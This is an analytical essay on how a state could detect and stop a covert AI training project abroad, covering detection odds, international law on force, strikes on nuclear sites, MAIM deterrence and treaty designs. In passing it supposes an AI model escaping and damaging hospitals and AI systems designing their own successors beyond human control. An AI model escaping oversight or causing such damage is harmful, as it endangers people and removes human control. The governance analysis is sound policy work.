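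A smaller staff makes a leak less likely. If each of 100 people who understood the project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 63 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. The real odds are unknown and depend on loyalty and fear. C could also stop staff from travelling or contacting foreigners. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews as an answer, but interviewers would need access to the staff.

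Technicians, like the Malaysian factory workers in Khan's network, may not know enough to report anything useful. A technician in C might know that the machines were training a model but not that anybody had hidden it from a regulator.

Without C's consent, D's intelligence agencies can recruit such a person, intercept communications or break into the project's computers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also produce a lot of disinformation and noise, and that human sources will become more important as a result.

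### Estimates of the chance of detection

The most optimistic figures come from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligent AI until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). According to *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the proposal, the group estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. The two countries would find the largest data centres by their size and power use, and trace the other chips through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

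These figures describe the share of chips that governments could find, not the chance of finding a particular project. If 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, those 303,000 chips would be enough for 15 projects like the one in C. The estimate assumes that the two leading AI powers are cooperating. D would be searching alone and would have Nvidia's records only if B shared them.

The plan's main example of a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 25 times as many as C's. The group thinks a project of that size would very probably be discovered, but this is little evidence about whether one with 20,000 chips would be. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain.

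Rodriguez and Cox also report the argument that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with legal projects. This would reassure a government that mainly fears losing a race, but D would still have reason to worry if the hidden model could do serious damage without being the best in the world.

Nuclear safeguards offer a possible comparison. The IAEA aims to detect about 90 per cent of significant diversions of nuclear material, but this target doesn't show how often inspectors find secret sites, and they missed large parts of Iraq's programme. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) builds a model around the target and wrongly infers from it that inspectors would miss about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment.

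No published study appears to estimate how many months it would take to find a project like the one in C. This is a serious gap because finding the project after the training run ended might help D prepare for the model or punish the company, but would not prevent the training.

### Suspicion and proof

Even a fairly accurate method would mostly flag innocent sites, because so few sites are hiding anything. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres is running a hidden project, and a method catches 90 per cent of hidden projects but wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. It would produce about 50 false alarms, and any site it flagged would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the right one. If a second method with the same accuracy also flagged the site, the chance would rise to about a quarter, and a third would raise it to 85 per cent. The chance rises this much only if the methods make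 unrelated mistakes. Analysts using satellite images and analysts using electricity records may both mistake the same cryptocurrency mine for an AI project.

Whether 85 per cent is enough depends on what D wants to do. That figure would easily justify more surveillance or a private question to C. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion, so B might act on similar evidence. A criminal court would require much more, as the International Court of Justice did in the Corfu Channel case.

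Other governments also need evidence they can check. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence is hard for third parties to verify, and the United States' mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 gave other governments good reason to be careful. D could make its case stronger by releasing the original images or letting an informant speak, but this might end its access to the project or endanger the informant. Commercial satellite pictures are easier to share because anyone can buy a new one and look.

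D would also have to prove what the project is doing, who controls it, and which law or agreement it breaks. A picture can show that C has a large data centre, and sales records can show that it contains H100s, but proving that the chips are training a particular model usually takes logs, code or a witness.

### Why closer checks expose secrets

Better evidence usually requires closer access, which reveals more than whether C is cheating. Detailed records of chip use could show how much computing power a legal project needs and when its next model will be ready. A device that intercepts data between chips might let someone steal the model. The location of a military data centre could help an enemy attack it.

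Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. He thinks AI could make the problem worse. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot cheating in monitoring data, but also infer secrets from it. The monitored state would then want to share less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could use that doubt to demand even closer checks.

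Technology may ease this conflict. For example, inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it, without taking the code or data home. Scher and Thiergart say this would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which they call "a tall order". They also advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because that would make checks much harder to agree on.

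C may therefore have a good reason to refuse a closer check even if nothing in the building breaks an agreement.

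## Sabotage and force without the host state's consent

If C refuses to act on D's evidence, D may consider destroying the project. International law allows this only in narrow circumstances, and training a model almost certainly isn't one of them. But states have bombed nuclear sites in other countries several times since 1981, and the legal consequences have ranged from a unanimous condemnation to almost nothing.

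### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter makes exceptions for force that the Security Council authorises under Article 42 and for self-defence under Article 51. A state may also use force in another country at that country's invitation, so C could ask D's soldiers to help its police close a heavily guarded site.

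Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A state's response to an armed attack must also be necessary and proportionate.

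Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defence. Some read the UN Charter's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" strictly. Others note that the Charter calls self-defence an "inherent" right, and argue that its drafters meant to keep the older customary rule. That rule goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show an instant and overwhelming need to act, with no time for deliberation.

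Many governments now accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept preventive force against a danger that might develop later. American and British government lawyers have taken a position in between, arguing that an attack can count as imminent if this is the victim's last good chance to prevent it.

The same rules apply to sabotage by computer. An operation that destroys machines the way a bomb would is probably a use of force. Deleting files or interrupting a training run may violate C's sovereignty without amounting to force. D could try to justify such an operation as a countermeasure, but only if C had already breached a duty to D.

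### Whether training a model can be an armed attack

A training run is a series of calculations inside a building and injures nobody in D, so it isn't an armed attack under any of these views, even if C's army is in charge. States routinely develop weapons without attacking anyone, and the International Court of Justice said in the Nicaragua case that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted.

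D's best argument would be that this is its last chance to act, because C can copy the finished weights abroad in under half an hour. But D would have to show that somebody was planning to attack it with the model, not just that the model could be used that way. A training run of several months also gives D time to approach C, B or the Security Council first.

The law of self-defence is poorly suited to accidents. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice considered whether the earlier attacks on shipping had been aimed at the United States. A badly tested model that escapes and damages hospitals in several countries isn't aimed at any of them, although it might do as much harm as a deliberate attack.

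### When the host state is unwilling or unable to act

Some states claim a right to defend themselves against a private group on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. The United States relied on this doctrine in September 2014, when it told the UN that Syria could not or would not stop Islamic State's attacks on Iraq. Supporters say a victim would otherwise have to put up with attacks launched from any country with a weak government. Mexico and Brazil have warned that such claims stretch the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The state that wants to attack also decides whether the host is unwilling or unable to act.

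The International Court of Justice has not settled the dispute. In 2005 it ruled against Uganda for sending troops into the Congo, partly because the Congo was not responsible for the rebel attacks Uganda complained of. The court declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could ever justify self-defence.

The doctrine deals only with where a state may defend itself. C may well be unwilling or unable to close a hidden AI project, but D must still face an actual or imminent armed attack before it can rely on the doctrine.

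| Situation in C | Could D lawfully use force there? |
|---|---|
| A company is training a model that D fears | No |
| C's government is training it | No |
| The company is using its model for deadly attacks on D, and C refuses to stop them | Perhaps, if the unwilling-or-unable doctrine is good law |
| C's government is about to launch a deadly attack on D with the model | Yes, if the law allows self-defence before an imminent attack |
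| C invites D to help close the site | Yes, within the limits of the invitation |
| The Security Council authorises force | Yes, within the limits of the authorisation |

If C doesn't know about the project, D would struggle to show that force was necessary without having told C first.

### The strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said it was defending itself against a future Iraqi bomb. Twelve days later all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to appropriate redress. The resolution also noted that Iraq had accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not joined, and that the IAEA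 was satisfied with those inspections. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Iraq does not appear to have received any compensation.

The strike wrecked the reactor, and Iraq never got it working. Iraq then put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret, which was much harder for outsiders to see than a reactor that foreign technicians and inspectors could visit. Historians disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one.

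The reaction to Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor was much quieter. Syria complained to the UN about an Israeli incursion, but it denied having a reactor and did not press the Security Council to act. Few governments criticised Israel, which did not officially admit the strike until 2018. This silence is weak evidence that states thought the strike was lawful, because Israel offered no legal justification for them to accept and Syria had good reason not to draw attention to the site. The strike worked against the reactor, which Syria never rebuilt, but Syria kept a large stock of uranium hidden until 2026.

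In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and other targets, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Both governments claimed self-defence. Iran had enriched uranium to a level far above what a power station needs, but in March American intelligence officials had said it was not building a weapon, which makes it hard to argue that a nuclear attack was imminent. Russia and China condemned the strikes. The G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and the Security Council passed no resolution like the one it adopted in 1981.

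Early estimates of how far the damage set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked American intelligence report, to nearly two years, according to the Pentagon. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again by March 2026. The effect on the programme remains uncertain because inspectors still can't get into the bombed sites. The strikes destroyed a lot of equipment, but they also left other governments knowing much less about what remained.

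None of the three countries had nuclear weapons when it was attacked, and in each case the attacker had much stronger air power. C might have nuclear weapons, and D might not have much stronger air power than C.

A strike on the data centre would also have to come before training finished, because afterwards a copy of the model could survive elsewhere. Israel bombed Osirak and the Syrian reactor before they had produced any plutonium. An early strike would destroy the project's machines, but the project could resume from a saved copy if it got new ones, so D would still need B to withhold replacements.

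### How exposed data centres are

No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI project. The closest case is Iran's attacks on Amazon's cloud computing sites in the Gulf during the 2026 war. Iranian drones damaged three of these sites on 1 March, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from firefighting. AGSI, a research institute that specialises in the Gulf, reports that two sites in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits and a drone struck near another in Bahrain. A second strike damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain in April.

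Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence work. In an armed conflict, a data centre that makes an effective contribution to military action can be a lawful target, but an ordinary commercial one generally can't. A much weaker justification is American support for the Gulf's AI industry, which Iran also cited, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry*.

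Brookings describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Operators can build underground or install air defences, but this is expensive and may not protect a site against a long campaign of cheap drone attacks. A host state can't guarantee a site's safety in an agreement with a foreign investor. It has legal power over the operator, though, and may be able to force the operator to hand over data or change how the site is run. A country that hosts a lot of American computing capacity could also use that capacity as leverage over the United States.

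Hosting also carries risks. Asia Society reports that the Emirati AI firm G42 was the only non-American company that Iran's Revolutionary Guards named as a possible target, and suggests that Gulf states may now look for computing partners besides the United States. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran tried to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans and failed.

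An attack on C's data centre could also draw in A, because the chips may belong to A's company. Brookings warns that the United States might take on new security commitments if important clusters are concentrated abroad. The United States and China will keep most of their own data centres at home, which gives them some protection according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. But experts said in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) that American sites could also be vulnerable to physical strikes or cyberattacks, and that the government has little spare capacity to replace them in wartime.

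### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep great powers from racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that overwhelmed its rivals and made their nuclear arsenals useless, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everybody. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use the technology peacefully, so they would disable the project before it was finished. If every government expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),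 by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

Stability depends on each side being able to see enough of what the other is building and to sabotage it, a condition that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also sets. Escalation also has to stay under control. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes, so that a government has chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states should discuss their red lines, avoid drastic hardening of their data centres and move towards verification.

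Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They think that pursuing dominance this way can be considered an act of war and that sabotage in response is self-defence. Under the UN Charter, however, D would need an armed attack to claim self-defence, and Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as force. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A public policy of threatening air strikes on a rival's data centres would therefore probably break the law even if the state never launched one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how governments will behave, but the law has not changed yet.

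### Objections to the theory

Critics doubt that a government could tell when a rival's AI project had reached the point that should trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI will take over research gradually, with no obvious moment to strike, and that waiting until research is fully automated would mean reacting very late. It also calls the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

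Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that threshold lies. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but the victim of such an attack would know that it had happened, while a government would have no such obvious sign that its rival's AI had started designing a successor.

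A second dispute is about whether sabotage would work. MIRI expects it to slow a project but not stop it, because developers can go back to an earlier version of the model and an attack on the hardware would probably miss many of the machines. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on protecting its project and other states learn something about its intentions if it presses on.

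Even if an attack were feasible, a threat to start a war over AI might not be believable. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over "ostensibly harmless activity". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, creating a dangerously unstable situation.

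Mazarr thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Neither side attacked the other in the Cold War because neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, while under MAIM both sides must stay ready to strike first. He and two RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself. They think states will be tempted to attack each other's projects anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation would make this less chaotic.

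That reply is persuasive only if governments come to believe that a rival could suddenly gain total dominance. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and sees little sign that officials in Washington or Beijing currently expect anything else. He wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, conceal and defend their own computers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient. Dispersed and concealed data centres would be harder to attack, but they would also make it harder to check whether a country was hiding a forbidden project.

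MAIM wouldn't help D much with the project in C. The project's 20,000 chips are about 0.1 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, too few for a serious bid for global dominance. D may also be too weak to threaten anyone. A company that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear sabotage, and the threat of sabotage gives it another reason to hide.

### Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed using force to uphold an international ban on large AI training runs. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he called on governments to shut down all large AI clusters and training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every AI chip sold. The ban would also apply to governments and armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should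 "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He considered a breach of the ban more frightening than a war between nations.

Yudkowsky later explained that he had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He wanted the policy to be clear so that no government would build a cluster because it mistakenly believed the others would back down.

Under MAIM, each state judges for itself whether its rival's project has become too dangerous. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the members instead agree on a limit beforehand and obey it themselves, so a country could hardly claim to be upholding the limit if it bombed a foreign data centre while running a larger one at home.

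A limit on computing power would also be easier to monitor than a limit on what AI can do. MIRI recommends setting red lines at this earlier stage, such as a limit on the concentration of chips in data centres. If the agreed limit were 10,000 chips, D would only have to show that C had 20,000, not what C was training on them. However, the members would give up many useful AI systems as well as dangerous ones.

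If C had joined the agreement, the other members could accuse it of breaking a promise. But Yudkowsky also supports using force against countries that never joined, and a treaty generally can't impose duties on a state without its consent. Its members also can't use it to give themselves a right to use force that the Charter denies them. Under Article 53, even regional organisations need the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action. A ban backed by 150 countries would make an attack on C look much less like one state's private judgment and might well reduce criticism afterwards, but it would not make the attack lawful without the Council's approval.

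MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for force as a last resort, after diplomacy has failed. In its notes to the treaty, MIRI says attacks should be narrowly targeted and stop once the threat is gone. It acknowledges that a treaty could leave the threat of force implicit, but argues that stating it makes the agreement more effective. MIRI wants force to be available so that the agreement also deters governments that wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. C's government might be one of these, and might decide that D was bluffing.

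## Proposals for a shared authority

A treaty could settle in advance who may enter a suspected data centre, giving D options besides asking C's police or bombing the building. No government has accepted such a treaty for AI, but researchers have drafted or sketched several. The proposals differ on who may demand an inspection, who decides whether it goes ahead, who acts if the host state refuses, and what happens to states that never joined.

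*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries, with trade limits on those that fail. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban large training runs and let the United States and China decide on inspections. States already share some authority and data in other areas. Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, has its own inspectors with a right of entry, and a few governments keep official data in "data embassies" on foreign soil. Proposals made by an American and a Chinese expert in September 2026 mainly aim to prevent accidental war, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

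| Design | Who may demand an inspection | Who decides | Who acts if the host state refuses | States outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | The international body can audit a country's regulator, but only the host state can invite it into a company | The host state for companies, the international body for certificates | Other certified states, through trade limits | They face the same trade limits |
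| MIRI's draft treaty | Members | The United States and China, which must both agree | Members, through pressure, sanctions and finally force | They get no AI chips, and members may try to stop their projects |
| Euratom | The European Commission | The Commission, with a court order if somebody resists | The host state's own authorities, which must get the inspectors in | It has no power over them |
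| Data embassy | The guest state controls entry | The guest state | Nobody, unless the agreement says so | It has no power over them |
| Expert proposals of September 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | They concern only the United States and China |

### Certifying whole countries

The certification plan borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. ICAO can't ground a plane, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to reach these markets therefore has a strong reason to supervise them properly.

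Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would do the same for AI. To get a certificate, a country would have to pass suitable laws and show that it can enforce them. It might have to license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips, and training runs above a set size, such as 10²⁴ calculations. Data centre operators would have to account for every high-end chip they bought and turn away unlicensed projects.

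Certified countries would ban imports of AI-dependent products from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these penalties into its own law to get a certificate. Somebody has to organise ordinary sanctions, whereas these would apply unless governments changed the rules. The paper acknowledges that the stronger version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

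It also cites research suggesting that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may be more willing to accept trade penalties for rules they already intend to keep, so the same penalties might work less well on a government that wants a hidden project.

Suppose A, B, C and D all have certificates when D learns about the 20,000 chips in C. D first has to take its evidence to C's regulator, because the organisation can't inspect a company on D's word. If C didn't know about the project, this may be enough. C's licensing law covers any data centre of that size, so its police have the legal grounds that Malaysia lacked in the Speedmatrix affair. If C has too few experts to work out what the machines are doing, it can ask the organisation to monitor the company on its behalf, although C's own officials would still have to impose any penalty.

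If C stalls, D can complain to the organisation, which would then assess C's regulator but not search the data centre. If C loses its certificate, B stops selling it chips, and A, B and D stop importing products that depend on its AI. C might well give in then, because the penalties also hurt companies that have nothing to do with the project.

But the 20,000 chips are already in the building, and makers who keep a model secret have no exports of it to lose. The audit and the decision on C's certificate could also take longer than the training run. C would then face a trade dispute, but it would already have the model that its neighbor D had tried to prevent.

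If C's army runs the project, D has no case under the plan, because it covers only civilian AI. That excludes anything a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues defend this by pointing out that private companies do most frontier development and that military agreements will take longer. Starting with civilian AI is sensible for negotiations, but the exclusion lets C escape the rules by moving the project to its defence ministry.

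Other designs add inspectors. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. The agency would develop in five phases, starting with tests of frontier models and trying out data centre inspections only in the last. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes letting a network of national AI safety institutes pause development above a threshold if the risks were unacceptable. This power goes much further than certification because the host state would no longer be the only one deciding whether to stop a project, although someone in C would still have to switch off the machines.

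### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's treaty limits who may have large numbers of chips as well as what they may do with them. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Members would have 120 days to find and register such clusters on their territory, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve each move.

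The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, as assumed earlier, the project in C would soon break the ban.

10²⁴ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 125,000 seconds ≈ 35 hours

Such a low limit makes the treaty easier to check but very restrictive, since developers had already trained dozens of models above it by 2025. MIRI chose it partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and partly because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. MIRI would also restrict research into such methods, because otherwise a dangerous model might eventually need so few chips that inspectors could never find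 them.

An Executive Council would run the treaty and approve challenge inspections. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and it could act only if both agreed. Either country could also veto decisions of the technical body, which would coordinate inspections and collect evidence from members.

The draft covers projects spread across several countries. Its notes give the example of a company in one country that hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop any part of the prohibited research done on its territory, which would help against a network like Khan's.

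Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would object to its joining as a state. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Suppose all four states have joined MIRI's treaty, and the company has put its 20,000 chips in an unregistered warehouse in C. B's sales records may reveal the project first, because the shipment needed the technical body's approval. If D finds the warehouse some other way, the number of chips is enough to prove a breach, because it is 1,250 times the limit. The treaty also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, so C couldn't defend the run by saying the company only wanted a better chatbot.

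D sends its evidence to the technical body and asks for a challenge inspection, which the United States and China must both approve. If C is a close ally of either, the request may fail at this step, and D would have to go back to persuading C. If both approve and C opens the warehouse, C must halt the run and put the chips under monitoring, which its own police can do.

If C refuses, the treaty provides for a dispute procedure meant to prevent unnecessary action against members. Diplomatic pressure and sanctions come next, with force as a last resort. C could probably hold out against D for a long time, but holding out against the United States and China together would be much harder. The treaty mainly offers D a chance to get those two governments on its side.

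If C never joined, members would refuse to supply it with AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, each other's reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence in non-member states. That promise would stop A from shielding its company in C, but it would not give anyone a legal right to enter C. MIRI expects that the United States and China could bring nearly every other state into the treaty by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. It says the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet, and proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

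### Standing access

Another option is to give inspectors regular access, so that no member has to request a challenge inspection. A similar proposal, published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, argues that the United States and China could agree to slow AI development without waiting for tamper-proof technology if they gave auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would work best for companies that everyone knows about. A company hidden in C would have no auditors, although an engineer who had worked there might later tell auditors about it.

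Inspecting data centres on this scale may be feasible. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, says the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That number of facilities is close to the upper estimate given earlier for data centres above 10 megawatts, though the estimate is probably too low and many of those data centres contain no AI chips. The centre compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of existing inspection systems.

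Euratom is the best example of an outside authority that can enforce its right to inspect. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, and Article 81 of its founding treaty gives them access at all times to the places, data and people they need to check civilian nuclear material. If anyone keeps them out, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. When a delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

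The Commission can also penalize a company itself, by taking away its nuclear material or putting it under outside administrators for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under administrators after a mistaken shipment of uranium to the United States.

An AI agency with the same powers would suit D well. The order to open the data centre would come from outside C, but C's own police would carry it out, so no foreign force would have to cross the border. But this would work only if C obeyed the order. EU members usually comply with the Court of Justice because they have tied their trade and much of their law to the same institutions, and no comparable union includes both the United States and China. Euratom's checks also leave out material meant for defence, so a military AI project could escape similar checks, just as it could escape certification.

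### Data embassies and site agreements

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that the host state agrees to treat much like a foreign embassy. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission. Estonia wanted its state to keep working if an invasion or cyberattack destroyed its computers at home. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would go much further by letting foreign governments and companies operate data centres in the kingdom under foreign law.

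These agreements show that a host state can give up some authority over a building on its territory without giving up the land. But they were written to keep the host out, which could make a covert AI project harder to stop. If A's government ran a project in its data embassy in C, C's police would no longer have the right to enter, and D would have to deal with A. A host state could avoid this by reserving the right to count the chips, or by requiring proof that nobody is using them for a large training run.

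C could also let inspectors in under a site agreement. B might refuse to sell chips to C unless C let officials from B, or from an international agency, enter the data centre at any time. Ireland has accepted something similar at Dublin airport, where American border officers question and search passengers before they fly to the United States. The officers can't arrest anyone, so they have to call the Irish police. Inspectors in C could have similarly limited powers, perhaps including authority to disconnect the machines until C's police arrived.

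C could still throw the inspectors out, because it would have the only police force near the building. But the other governments would know immediately that something was wrong, and B could hold back the next delivery. Such an agreement would also be much quicker to negotiate than a world treaty. It would not help against a company that got its chips from smugglers or from a supplier that attached no conditions.

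### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

The September 2026 proposals came from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times reports that Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack by the US or China on the other's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has officially endorsed these ideas.

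These proposals would restrict how the United States and China use AI, but not who may develop it. A hotline between Washington and Beijing might help if an escaped model attacked the United States from China, since Washington could ask whether Beijing had ordered the attack. But Washington would have no way to check the answer, and a government hiding an AI project would be unlikely to disclose it if asked.

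*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, addresses checking more directly. It discusses how to turn broad AI goals into specific claims that another country can check, and describes three complementary approaches, one based on oversight, one on proofs and one on infrastructure. The paper acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity and need further research, testing and discussion with the authorities.

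Lawyers are working on the same problem. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, an agreement on AI could include limits that outsiders can check. This would greatly help a country that suspects a hidden project elsewhere, but the country hosting the project would still have to allow the checks.

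### Objections to a shared authority

States have accepted foreign inspectors at nuclear and chemical plants, so sovereignty doesn't rule out inspecting data centres. Espionage is a harder problem, especially for the leading countries. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that some states used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. They propose keeping the international organisation out of companies unless the host state invites it, so that national regulators would see the secrets instead. This protects companies well, but D would have to rely on regulators who may also want to protect those companies.

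MIRI proposes letting foreign inspectors see a declared project's code and data under supervision. What they looked at would be recorded, and they couldn't take away storage devices. These rules would make it harder to steal a model, but an inspector could still remember a clever training method, which may be worth more to a rival than the files.

Inspectors may also abuse their access for other purposes. In 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made it easier for other governments to refuse such inspections. An AI agency could reduce this risk by recruiting its own staff and letting the host country see their equipment. But it would still need tips from intelligence services, which would know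 a lot about what the inspectors were looking for.

MIRI's treaty could also help a government control its own citizens. It provides for interviews with AI researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. MIRI acknowledges that an authoritarian government could misuse such powers, and suggests keeping them narrow, transparent and under the control of several countries. MIRI also argues that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close may reasonably find this argument unconvincing.

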